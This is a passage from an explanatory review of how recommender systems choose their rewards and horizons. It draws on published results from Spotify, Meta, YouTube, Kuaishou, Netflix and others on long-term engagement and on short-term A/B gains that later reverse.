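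Both versions increased visits in live tests. The diversity version's advantage grew during the test, and the home-page version's advantage came mainly from infrequent visitors. YouTube's 2024 ranker estimated future satisfaction directly, which is a more general approach.

### Listening habits at Spotify

Spotify narrowed the question from whether a recommendation makes someone use the app more to whether it starts a lasting habit with one podcast. For shows that a user has never heard, Maystre and colleagues rank by:

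score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

Return days are the days in the following two months when the user comes back to the show. If show A has a 10% chance of a first listen and one expected return day, it scores 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.20. Show B, with a 6% chance and five expected return days, scores 0.06 × (1 + 5) = 0.36 and ranks first. A system that predicted only first listens would choose A.

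The reward weights every day equally over a fixed 60-day horizon and excludes later days. The team also considered discounting by γ = 59/60 per day, which has the same effective length but gives day 60 only about 36% of the weight of day 0.

This design also credits a recommendation only for the listening it causes. The credit is the increase in the chance of a listen, multiplied by the extra future listening that follows from that listen. For unfamiliar shows, almost all the credit belongs to the recommendation. When Spotify selected shows for some users but withheld the recommendations, those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the shows as users who saw the recommendations.

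Maystre and colleagues tested the score against a policy that used the same prediction of first listens but left out return days. Nothing else differed, so this is an unusually clean test of the horizon. In one experiment, each user received one recommendation in a home-screen banner. Among the 63% of users for whom the choice of policy could matter, the score increased minutes spent on the recommended show over 60 days by 81% and days of listening to it by 32%, but reduced first listens. The shows users were most likely to try were often not the ones they kept listening to.

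A second experiment changed the order of a whole row of podcasts for nine weeks. Total podcast listening in the eighth week rose by 1.7%, and 5.4% more users made a lasting discovery. The 1.7% is smaller than the 81% mostly because it covers every podcast on the app, while the 81% covers listening to a single recommended show. The 1.7% is more important because the score doesn't account for old habits that a new one may displace, and the rise in total listening shows that displacement did not cancel the gain.

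#### Learning before the sixty days are up

The method is weak on new shows because it learns a show's return days only from people who discovered it at least 60 days ago. Until a show has such listeners, the method has to use a default value. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) describes Spotify's solution, which updates an estimate for each show daily as partial evidence comes in.

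The belief starts from older shows, whose full histories reveal how listening in the first days relates to listening in the following weeks. As an invented example, suppose that past shows averaged 5 return days, with a variance of 4 between shows. After ten days, a new show's early listeners are coming back at a rate that historically led to 9 return days, and that projection also has an error variance of 4. The two sources are equally reliable, so the estimate becomes 7. A week later the projection is still 9 but its error variance has fallen to 1. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives:

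(5/4 + 9/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 8.2

Spotify's version does this with a vector of 60 daily outcomes and the correlations between them. The full algorithm chooses shows using Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each show from the current belief and recommends the show with the highest draw. It therefore explores by occasionally recommending shows with uncertain prospects.

In simulations based on real listening histories, the team compared the impatient method with two simpler ones. One waited for the full 60 days, and the other used a proxy, judging a show by whether the listener came back to it the next day. The proxy method never learned to pick the best shows, however much data it received. The impatient method did almost as well as a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days at once. But when the team replaced the belief learned from older shows with an uninformative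 one, the impatient method did no better than waiting, so early feedback is useful only if the system has already learned what such feedback usually leads to.

The live test ran for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. Its control group used Maystre and colleagues' earlier method, with the 60-day wait. The figures below are per recommendation seen.

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
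|---|---|---|
| First listens | Nearly +30% | Slightly down |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

Spotify then introduced the method for all its users. The version in the live test ranked shows by the average of the belief and did no deliberate exploration. The results therefore support faster updating, but Thompson sampling was tested only in the simulations. The results also count only listening that began on one row of recommendations, not total time in the app.

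### A small correction to ad auctions

Spotify could rebuild the score for a row of podcasts. Meta had to be more careful with its advertising auctions, which bring in its revenue. An ad's score there is roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a conversion, meaning a purchase, a subscription or whatever else the advertiser wants. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, added a second term:

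new score = (1 − α) × auction score + α × Q

Here Q is the expected number of conversions over about the next two weeks if the system shows this ad now and then carries on as before. A step is a day, and the 15-day window corresponds to γ of about 0.8, since 0.8¹⁵ is only 0.035. The team set α at 0.96, but the two terms are on different scales, and Q made up less than 8% of the total.

This is one-step policy improvement. The system estimates the long-run value of its current policy and favours choices that would improve on it, rather than searching for the best possible policy. If the estimates of Q are exact, the change cannot reduce long-run conversions. When the new score picks a different ad, that ad has a lower auction score than the old winner, so it must have a higher Q to win. The guarantee does not cover Meta's revenue, and it is weaker when a neural network estimates Q.

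In a six-week A/B test with about 40 million users in each group, conversions rose by 4–10% while the number of ads shown stayed about the same. The longer horizon may not explain this gain, because Q also includes the immediate conversion. The old auction ranked ads by bid times conversion rate, so giving any extra weight to conversions, even only immediate ones, should produce more of them. Xu and colleagues do not report a version with the same added term and γ = 0, which would have shown how much the longer horizon contributed. They were already working on a window of up to 60 days.

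### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, compared far-sighted recommenders with short-sighted ones and found that the far-sighted ones did worse. They used four public collections of film ratings that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning. A neural network trained on the ratings simulated the user, and each recommender made 40 consecutive recommendations. As the team raised γ from 0 towards 0.99, the total reward gradually fell.

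The table compares one learning method at γ = 0 (the "greedy" version) and γ = 0.95. The last column compares greedy choice with beam search, a planning method that extends only the ten most promising sequences of recommendations at each step.

| Dataset | Average rating, γ = 0 | Average rating, γ = 0.95 | Greedy result as a share of beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 5.116 | 5.079 | 99.60% |
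| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 4.680 | 4.689 | 98.44% |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 4.536 | 4.483 | 99.81% |
| Netflix | 4.689 | 4.608 | 99.74% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that these datasets contain almost no long-run effects to learn, rather than that long horizons do not help recommenders. The beam search supports this. It plans ahead using the simulated user directly, so it does not have to learn long-run values from noisy data, yet it gains less than 2%. Planning gained more than half a percent on only one dataset, which is also the only one where γ = 0.95 came out ahead.

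One would expect this from the data. A rating records what someone thought of a film, not whether they cancelled their subscription afterwards. The simulated users never leave, whatever the system shows them, so the churn example, in which one dislike ends the session, could not occur here.

If today's recommendation has no effect on later ratings, the same policy is best at every γ, and a perfect learner would score as well at 0.99 as at 0. The drop in reward therefore measures the extra noise and error that a long horizon adds, in a setting where it offers almost no benefit. This result corresponds to the "immediate effect" column of the table at the start of this section.

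The beam search is not conclusive, though. It keeps only ten sequences at a time, so it tends to discard any that begin with low rewards, which a far-sighted policy might need. The simulator could also have missed slow changes in taste that are present in the ratings. A gap between greedy choice and beam search would prove that planning can help in a simulator, but finding no gap is weaker evidence that it cannot.

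Kuaishou's simulator, in which users leave and come back, gave the opposite result: γ = 0.9 outperformed γ = 0. A simulator can show a benefit from looking ahead only if its builders included delayed effects of recommendations. Spotify's experiments avoided this limitation by using real listeners, who could form habits or not, and the policy that looked 60 days ahead won. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing greedy choice with beam search before using a dataset to test long-horizon methods, and always including a greedy model in the comparison.

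## Do learned rewards do better than linear ones?

Spotify tested its horizon by adding one term to a score and changing nothing else. A similarly controlled test of the reward would train two copies of a recommender on the same signals, over the same horizon and with equal tuning effort. One copy would combine the signals with fixed weights and the other with a learned model. No platform appears to have published such a test on live users. Companies usually report the gain from replacing an old formula with a new learned system, and the learned part is often the ranking score rather than the reward used in training.

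### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

Wu and colleagues start by modelling how a user goes through a list of videos. The user looks at the first video and clicks on it with probability p_clk, abandons the page with probability p_abd, or otherwise moves on to the second video and faces the same choices. Both probabilities depend on the user and the video.

If R_clk is the future satisfaction expected after a click on a video, and R_abd the future satisfaction expected after the user leaves the page, the video's lift is the difference:

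lift = R_clk − R_abd

The value of the whole page is R_abd plus, for each video, the chance that the user clicks on it times its lift. To maximise this value, the system sorts the videos by:

score = p_clk / (p_clk + p_abd) × lift

The fraction is the chance that the user clicks, given that they either click or leave at this video. To see where the rule comes from, take two neighbouring videos, A and B, and write p, a and L for each one's click probability, abandonment probability and lift. The two orders are worth:

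A first: p_A L_A + (1 − p_A − a_A) p_B L_B

B first: p_B L_B + (1 − p_B − a_B) p_A L_A

Subtracting one from the other shows that A belongs on top if p_A L_A (p_B + a_B) is greater than p_B L_B (p_A + a_A), which is the ranking rule with the fractions multiplied out. The videos further down don't affect this comparison, because the chance of getting past both A and B is the same in either order.

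Suppose that video A has a lurid thumbnail, which attracts clicks but drives away just as many people.

| | p_clk | p_abd | Lift | Click rate × lift | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Video B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 12 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

Ranking by click rate times lift puts A first, and the rule puts B first. If the page has only these two videos, putting A first adds 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.72, and putting B first adds 1.2 + 0.88 × 2.0 = 2.96. Putting A first adds less because 40% of users then never reach B.

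YouTube's first version used the simpler product, click rate times lift. It replaced a hand-built formula that engineers had tuned with Bayesian optimisation. The tests lasted on the order of weeks.

| Change | Effect on long-term satisfaction, whole platform | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate × lift replaces the hand-built formula | +0.21% | 0.04% to 0.38% |
| The click-and-abandon fraction replaces click rate | +0.66% | 0.60% to 0.72% |
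| The value of leaving is set to zero | −0.46% | −0.49% to −0.43% |

Replacing the reward formula produced the smallest gain, even though it changed many things at once. The larger gain came from a better model of how people read a page, with the reward unchanged.

The last row is the most instructive, because setting the value of leaving to zero means the system no longer accounts for how much a click improves on what the user would have done anyway. Suppose leaving is worth 10, video C has a click fraction of 0.8 and an R_clk of 12, and video D has a click fraction of 0.5 and an R_clk of 16. If the value of leaving is ignored, C scores higher, with 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 against 0.5 × 16 = 8 for D. If it is subtracted from R_clk, D scores higher, with 0.5 × 6 = 3 against 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for C.

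In the live test, ignoring the value of leaving the watch page raised that page's contribution to the metric by 0.2% but lowered the metric for the whole platform by 0.46%. A team responsible only for the watch page would have launched the change. More training on the same reward would not have helped, since the system was already improving on that reward. This is similar to a short-horizon trap, except that the reward leaves out what happens outside the page.

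Even this ranker is partly linear. It predicts a separate lift for each of YouTube's goals and adds them up:

score = p_clk / (p_clk + p_abd) × (lift₁ + w₂lift₂ + w₃lift₃ + …)

When the weights were fixed, routine engineering work upset the balance between goals. One change to the model's architecture moved a secondary metric by 13.15%. YouTube now recalculates the weights during training. It looks for the weights that disturb the main goal least while keeping the score's correlation with each secondary reward above a set minimum. The search uses videos that the system promoted to the top at random. With this method, the same architecture change moved the metric by only 1.46%.

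### Learning the weights of a linear formula

A company can also keep its weighted sum and learn the weights from a north-star metric. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) applies this to two short-video platforms with more than 160 million monthly users each. The ranking score was a weighted sum of nine predicted behaviours. The existing weights were a strong baseline because engineers had searched for those that correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of live tests.

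The team gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks. Because they knew the probability of every draw, they could reweight the recorded data to estimate the results of weights they had never deployed. They then chose the weights with the best lower confidence bound, which guards against a setting that looks good only by luck.

Retention was too noisy to learn from even with this much data. The confidence interval for the new weights extended to a 300% gain, which no ranking change could produce. The team instead used a metric learned from past A/B tests, designed to detect changes in the north-star metric with as few users as possible. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) describes the method, which restricts the learned metric to a linear combination. The team therefore used a linear reward to set the weights of another weighted sum.

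| 95% confidence interval after 14 days | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learned metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

On platform A, the learned metric rose but retention did not measurably change. On platform B, retention rose too, but the team had also learned separate weights for each feed, and that extra flexibility may explain the difference. Either way, a carefully tuned linear formula still had room for improvement, so better weights might provide some of the gain that companies credit to learned rankers.

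How a system learns its weights also matters. *GRADE* (2025) reports a two-week test of two ways to learn personalised weights, compared against the production formula in Kuaishou's marketplace search. Supervised learning raised the click rate by 0.73% and the conversion rate by 0.03%, while reinforcement learning raised them by 0.60% and 1.19%. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Pinterest prefers to search for its weights outside the ranker because engineers can then add a reward or enforce a product constraint more easily.

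### Changing the shape of the ranking score

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *xMTF*, come closest to isolating the effect of the ranking score's shape. They built a simulator from Kuaishou's data, compared several ways of combining six predicted behaviours, and measured total watch time per session in seconds.

| How the system sets the weights | Weighted sum | Weighted sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
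| One set for everybody | 897.5 | 931.2 |
| Personalised, with Tencent's BatchRL-MTF | 1,137.3 | 1,185.4 |
| Personalised, with the best method tested | 1,153.3 | 1,194.7 |

Within each row, only the formula differs. Taking logarithms added about 4% with every method. Using reinforcement learning to personalise the weights added over 20%, so the formula mattered much less than personalisation and the learning method.

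The team's system, xMTF, replaces each weight with a learned curve that differs between users, then adds up the results, so the twentieth minute of viewing can count for less than the first. xMTF reached 1,279.7 seconds of watch time, 7% more than the best formula. But this depended on a penalty that discourages the curves from sloping downwards, so that a higher predicted chance of a like does not lower a video's score. Without the penalty, watch time fell to 732.8 seconds, well below the plain sum that uses the same weights for everybody.

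In a seven-day live test, xMTF raised daily watch time by 0.833% over a formula whose weights the platform had set by reinforcement learning. The test changed both the formula and the training procedure, and the results do not include retention.

He, Xu and colleagues (2025) do report retention in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*. They replaced another of Kuaishou's formulas, a hand-tuned product of functions rather than a sum, with a neural network that compares all of the roughly 500 candidates for a request. A seven-day retention measure rose by 0.196% and 0.133% in the two feeds they tested.

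They also tested versions of the network with one component removed or altered. All changes below are relative to the old formula.

| Version | Time in the app | Comments | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +1.392% | +0.695% | +0.330% |
| Scores each video without comparing it with the others | +1.094% | −0.720% | −1.235% |
| Fixed weights in training | +1.233% | −7.414% | −8.088% |
| Interactions not divided by viewing time | +1.242% | −6.664% | −10.826% |

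The full system learns to rank well on many predicted behaviours at once. During training, it gives more weight to any behaviour on which the newest model ranks worse than the previous one. When the weights were fixed, time in the app still rose, but comments and shares fell sharply. He and colleagues say no weights they tuned by hand matched the adaptive ones.

The last row concerns how the system values interactions. Suppose someone has 20 seconds and there are three videos. The first lasts 20 seconds and has a 0.8 chance of an interaction, the second lasts 10 seconds and has a 0.7 chance, and the third lasts 5 seconds and has a 0.4 chance. Ranking by the chance of an interaction fills the session with the first video, for 0.8 expected interactions. Ranking by the chance per second shows the other two instead, for 1.1 expected interactions in 15 seconds.

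Both of these changes alter only what the network learns to maximise, and each changed comments by seven or eight percentage points. The full system's advantage over the old formula was 0.7%. A learned ranker with a poorly chosen target can evidently do worse than a formula on much of what a platform cares about. The team gives no retention figures for the altered versions, so it is unclear whether the loss of comments and shares would have led any users to leave Kuaishou.

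### Changing the reward used in training

The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the few live tests that change the training reward itself. On the shopping platform Taobao, a language model chooses settings for each user's recommendations, such as the ranking weights and the number of candidates from each source. One reward is a formula that compares a list of products with what the user clicked, added to their cart or bought over the next two days, and takes a weighted sum of the matches. The other is a learned model that predicts clicks and purchases for every product on the list, and takes a weighted sum of expected clicks, purchases and sales.

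Compared with the formula, the learned reward raised the share of users who bought something by 2.30% in one shopping section and 0.87% in another. Sales fell by 0.74% in the first and rose by 0.68% in the second. These results come from single runs and have no confidence intervals.

The most likely advantage of the learned reward is that it nearly always distinguishes good settings from bad ones. The formula gave a score of zero to 26% of the settings tried, and in 52% of requests it gave every candidate the same score, so the system could learn nothing from those requests. *RecoMind* (2025) found a similar problem in a simulation with 100 users. Training on the predicted probability of a reaction brought steady improvement, while training on whether the reaction happened, scored 1 or 0, showed no gain after 500,000 samples. But a linear reward can also use predicted probabilities, so this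 is not an argument against adding signals together.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares Kuaishou's viewing-time reward with a learned reward model that blends several objectives, and each did best on what it counted. In the main app, the reward model raised time spent by 0.269% and comments by 15.5% over the previous system, while the viewing-time reward raised time spent by 0.299% and comments by 0.9%. The two versions also learned from different examples, since the reward model scored recommendations that the system generated for training and the viewing-time reward scored videos that people had seen.

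The choice of training examples can matter a great deal. In a separate test, Kuaishou kept the viewing-time reward and added videos recommended by OneRec to the training data. The effect on comments went from −5.0% to +6.4%. The version with the added videos had the same set-up as the viewing-time version in the first test, where comments rose by 0.9%, so the comment figures are too unstable to judge the rewards by.

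Offline experiments can hold more things fixed. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) compares four rewards for a generative recommender. A simple rule rewards the system only for predicting the item the user chose next, and a refined version also penalises wrong items more if the system ranked them highly. The other two rewards come from models: one measures similarity of meaning, and the other uses a conventional recommender's predictions. The model-based rewards kept rising as accuracy fell, and the refined rule did best. The rules had an advantage, though, because the test measured almost exactly what they rewarded.

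JD.com, like Netflix, found that better offline scores do not always lead to better results with users. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* reports that a version that did not use reward-model feedback selectively improved some offline reward measures but had no significant effect on engagement in a live test. In a later test, the selective version raised three engagement measures by 0.27% to 0.43%.

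#### Removing one part of a composite reward

Other recent studies remove parts of a composite reward. *ProRL* (2026) gradually leads users towards a chosen item, using a reward with one part for clicks and two for progress towards that item. Dropping any part lowered all three measures on all three datasets. *Optimizing Long-Term User Engagement in Short-Video Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (Di, 2026) compared rewards in a simulator. Sessions averaged 289.5 seconds with clicks alone, 330.1 with watch time alone and 345.9 with a weighted sum of clicks, watch time and social interactions.

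Such results may simply mean that the extra signal made learning easier, although both papers take them as proof that every part is necessary. A system that loses on the measures it was trained on cannot have found its best policy, as in JD.com's comparison of click and return-time rewards.

### What each comparison isolates

*GFlowGR* (2025), a paper on training generative recommenders, comes closest to the clean test because it keeps the same three reward signals and changes only how the system combines them. The table lists it with the other main comparisons.

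| Comparison | Way of combining signals | Signals or target | Horizon | Tuning or training | What explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ranker against formula | Changed | Unclear | Changed | Changed | The new system as a whole |
| Wu and colleagues, value of leaving set to zero | Same | Changed | Shorter for users who leave | Same | Ignoring what users do after leaving |
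| Jeunen and colleagues, platform A | Same | Changed | Similar | Changed | The method of choosing weights |
| Cao and colleagues, sum against logarithms | Changed | Same | Same | Same | The shape of the ranking score, in simulation |
| He and colleagues, network against formula | Changed | Changed | Similar | Changed | The new system as a whole |
| He and colleagues, fixed against adaptive weights | Same | Weights changed | Same | Changed | The weights in the training target |
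| *MARS Technical Report* | Changed | Changed | Changed | Unclear | The reward, but not any one feature of it |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Changed | Changed | Similar | Different examples | The reward and the examples together |
| *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* | Changed | Changed | Same | Same | The reward, judged by next-item accuracy |
| *GFlowGR* | Changed | Same | Same | Weights or network learned | The way of combining signals, offline |

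*GFlowGR* compares a plain sum, a sum with learned weights and a small neural network on the Beauty dataset. Learned weights improved the top five recommendations and matched the plain sum on the top ten. The neural network brought no improvement. This evidence favours keeping the sum and learning its weights. However, the experiment used one dataset and three signals, and it measured only how well the recommendations predicted users' choices, so it could not have detected a reward that predicts those choices well but drives people away over the following months.

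## How often do short-term gains turn into long-term losses?

Even a live test may miss a reward that slowly drives people away if the test lasts only two weeks. If early gains often became losses, platforms that rely on short tests would keep launching changes that hurt them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that early gains seldom become losses. Most of the experts at their workshop did not see sign reversals, where an effect starts positive and becomes negative or the other way round, as a common problem. They thought the published literature overstates the danger because reversals are more interesting to read about.

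### Evidence that early results usually point the right way

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest comparison, which covers 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. For each version, it compares the launch decision that a simple forecast from 14 days of data would have produced with the decision after 63 days of measurement. The two decisions agreed about 95% of the time.

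That figure is high largely because most new versions do not qualify for launch at either point. The forecast identified 65% of the versions that qualified at 63 days, and 79% of the versions it selected did qualify. The three percentages imply that roughly 96 in every 1,000 versions qualified at 63 days. Following the forecast would mean launching about 62 of these, missing 34 and wrongly launching another 17. The launch decisions would therefore match the 63-day result for about 949 of the 1,000 versions, compared with 904 under a rule of never launching anything.

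A better sign that reversals are rare is that the forecast never favoured a version that proved significantly harmful at 63 days. But the 63-day result is an average that includes the first 14 days, so it can hide a later loss. If a new ranking raises viewing by 1% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2% for seven weeks, the average is still a gain of about 0.07%.

Microsoft's experience was similar. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) could not find any test in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction because users got used to a change or tired of its novelty. More often, significant effects grew in their original direction.

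Kohavi and colleagues also explain why engineers see reversals that are not there. If a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after 21 days. As more data come in, the estimate moves towards zero, which looks like a trend.

In other tests, gains have shrunk or grown over time without turning into losses. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest test of notification badges in which the gain in daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5%, and a YouTube test of more varied recommendations in which the gain in daily viewers grew over more than four months.

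Each of these comparisons follows a single measure over time, so they do not show whether a proxy such as clicks predicts retention well. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that the two usually agree, since many ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction.

### Engagement-ranked and chronological feeds

The main evidence for ranking by engagement comes from tests that gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead. After a workshop with experts from seven platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues collected the public results in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

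| Test | Length | Change on the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent down 3% and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 20% on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 10% on average |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

Several platforms told the workshop that retention fell too, and that the losses lasted for months or years. Cunningham estimates that engagement-ranked feeds have 1–9% more daily active users in the long run and 10–99% more time spent. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the review, argued in an interview with Hendrix (*Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024) that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

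Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar case in September 2026 against an Australian plan to make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. He said that on a chronological feed engagement can fall by as much as 50%, satisfaction scores drop sharply, and posts from companies, brands and publishers fill the feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

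Constantin objects that less engagement is not in itself a harm, and that Australia's legislators see heavy use as the problem they are trying to solve. This is a fair reply to the engagement figure, but it does not explain the drop in satisfaction.

However, the tests do not isolate engagement ranking. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds were full production systems whose formulas included many other terms, such as measures of quality, while the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters. In the 2020 tests, chronological order raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Some of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore come from the parts of the formula that limit the effect of engagement.

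The tests also measured only the effects on viewers. Constantin argues that professional accounts post so often because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it. If so, the few users who were moved to a chronological feed still saw posts made for a ranked one. If everyone moved, creators would have different reasons to post, and the result could be better or worse than the tests suggest.

Chronological order is also a weak baseline, so a ranked feed can outperform it and still be in a short-term trap. The experts at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought platforms could retain even more users by giving weight to quality and survey answers.

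More people can now turn ranking off. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general gave US teenagers an opt-out on Instagram in December 2026 (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out of the Instagram*). Australia's opt-out bill moved further through the Senate in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation*). But people who opt out differ from people who do not, so observing their later behaviour cannot replace a randomised test.

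### Where reversals happen

Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more likely with signals of content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing. The best-known cases involve quality or relevance.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms from its ranking formula | About 0.4% more posts seen after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
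| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after 3 months |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Fewer visits | More use after 1 year |
| Bing makes its search results less relevant | More effort spent refining searches | Less frequent visits |

#### Quality signals

Facebook's quality terms lower the scores of posts such as clickbait and links to ad farms, which are websites built mainly to show advertisements. The company removed some of these terms for a random group of users, and the clickbait and ad-farm terms mattered most. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active.

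The one-month figure comes from a leaked company document and the two-year finding from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues cite both but don't say how large the later decline was. Facebook probably kept changing its formula during those two years, so the removal of the original terms may not account for the whole difference.

YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, the upper end of the usual test length, the demotion looked like a mistake. By three months, watch time had recovered and passed the holdout group's.

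Cunningham's explanation is that engagement measures how good an item looks, while its real quality may become clear only later. If honest publishers pick their most clickable headline from the true ones, and dishonest publishers pick theirs from all possible headlines, the most clickable headlines will be false more often than average. Readers learn to distrust tempting headlines but keep clicking because some are true, so the problem persists. Ranking by immediate reaction is safer for jokes and pictures, which people can judge on sight.

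Facebook's internal analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be of low quality. Such a correlation can be misleading if it is measured only on posts that people saw. If the ranking formula penalises low quality, people see a low-quality post only when it is very engaging, so quality and engagement are negatively correlated among the posts they see even if the two are unrelated among all posts.

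Some engaging material does not cause a reversal. Cunningham reports that sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics, often raises retention as well as engagement, and that demoting it often lowers both. A platform that demotes such content may not see its users come back the way YouTube's did. The short-run and long-run figures agree in these cases, but that does not show that the content is good for the people who see it.

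#### Notifications

In a company post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook data scientists describe a test in which they sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. Visits fell at first, which suggested a trade-off between satisfying users and keeping them active. The team let the test run for a year, and use slowly recovered, then rose above its level under the old system. They concluded that people who were interrupted less began to open Facebook more often on their own.

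A recommender rewarded for visits within a day of a notification would have learned to send more notifications. A horizon of several weeks might not have helped either, because the recovery took so long.

#### Search results

A search engine can collect more queries by answering them badly. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in a Bing experiment that gave people very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked more useful by comparison. To see why the first figure is misleading, they break down the total:

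queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

More queries per session can mean people are struggling, while more sessions per user usually means they are satisfied. If queries per session rise by 10%, total queries per user still fall once sessions per user drop by more than about 9%. Bing therefore made sessions per user a central part of its measure for judging experiments.

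The bug showed that poor results can raise short-term measures, but not whether queries or revenue later fell. A separate Bing experiment, published in 2013, deliberately made search results less relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that people at first put more effort into completing the same tasks, then gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

#### Monetisation and pricing

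Games can raise revenue by pressing players to spend, then lose it as players leave. Advertising can also bring an immediate gain and a loss that builds over time. In a Pandora experiment on the number of ads in its music streams, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

As an invented example, suppose extra advertisements raise revenue per hour of listening by 5%. If listening has fallen by 3% after two months, total revenue is up by about 1.9%. If the fall reaches 7% after a year, total revenue is down by about 2.4%. The gain turns into a loss because the fall in listening keeps growing.

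Pricing results can reverse even when people's behaviour doesn't change. At Airbnb, a night's stay is on sale for a long time beforehand, and the best price depends on how many days remain. A short test covers only part of that period, so a pricing rule can look bad if that part is when it performs worst. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last four months.

### Why the count may be too low

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop. They know of at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Platforms tend to reserve such long tests for their most important changes.

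The tests that continue are also a selected group, because teams usually stop a test early if it shows a large loss. Kohavi and colleagues see little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. A company that followed this advice strictly could have dropped YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos or Facebook's cut in notifications before the recovery, and neither would then have counted as a reversal.

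Early gains that turn into losses are easier to miss because, once a change has launched, the company can detect the loss only if it has kept some users on the old version. Even then, the finding may be unwelcome. Ravi Iyer, another co-author of the review and a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

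Noise also hides reversals. Microsoft's search for them required a significant effect in one direction followed by one in the other. Kohavi and colleagues found that the confidence interval for the percentage change in sessions per user hardly narrows as a test runs longer, because differences between users grow along with the average. A real reversal in that metric could therefore appear as a clear gain followed by an inconclusive result, which the search would miss.

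Losses in satisfaction or well-being are even harder to detect. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had received a major set of ranking changes and users who had gone without them for six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against treating such results as proof that ranking has no effect, partly because experiments on individual users miss changes in what publishers produce.

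#### An average over the wrong changes

Even an accurate overall rate would be a poor guide to how often changes to the reward reverse. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 tests a year, of which 100 change the reward. If 20 of those 100 reverse, along with one in 1,000 of the others, the platform sees about 30 reversals. Reversals would then be rare overall, at 0.3% of all tests, even though one in five changes to the reward reversed.

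These numbers are invented, and no published study gives the real ones. The Netflix comparison is more relevant than most, because all 200 tests were of personalisation algorithms. But Zhang and colleagues do not separate versions with a new reward from versions that optimised the old reward with a better model.

Changes to rewards may turn short-term gains into long-term losses more often than other product changes do. A new button changes one part of a product, and its effect on clicks is mostly incidental. A new reward trains the system to recommend whatever increases the rewarded behaviour, including clickbait if the reward is based on clicks. The cases involving quality signals fit this pattern, but there are too few to estimate a rate.

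#### A recommender that keeps learning

A test can also end before the recommender has finished reacting to it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users.

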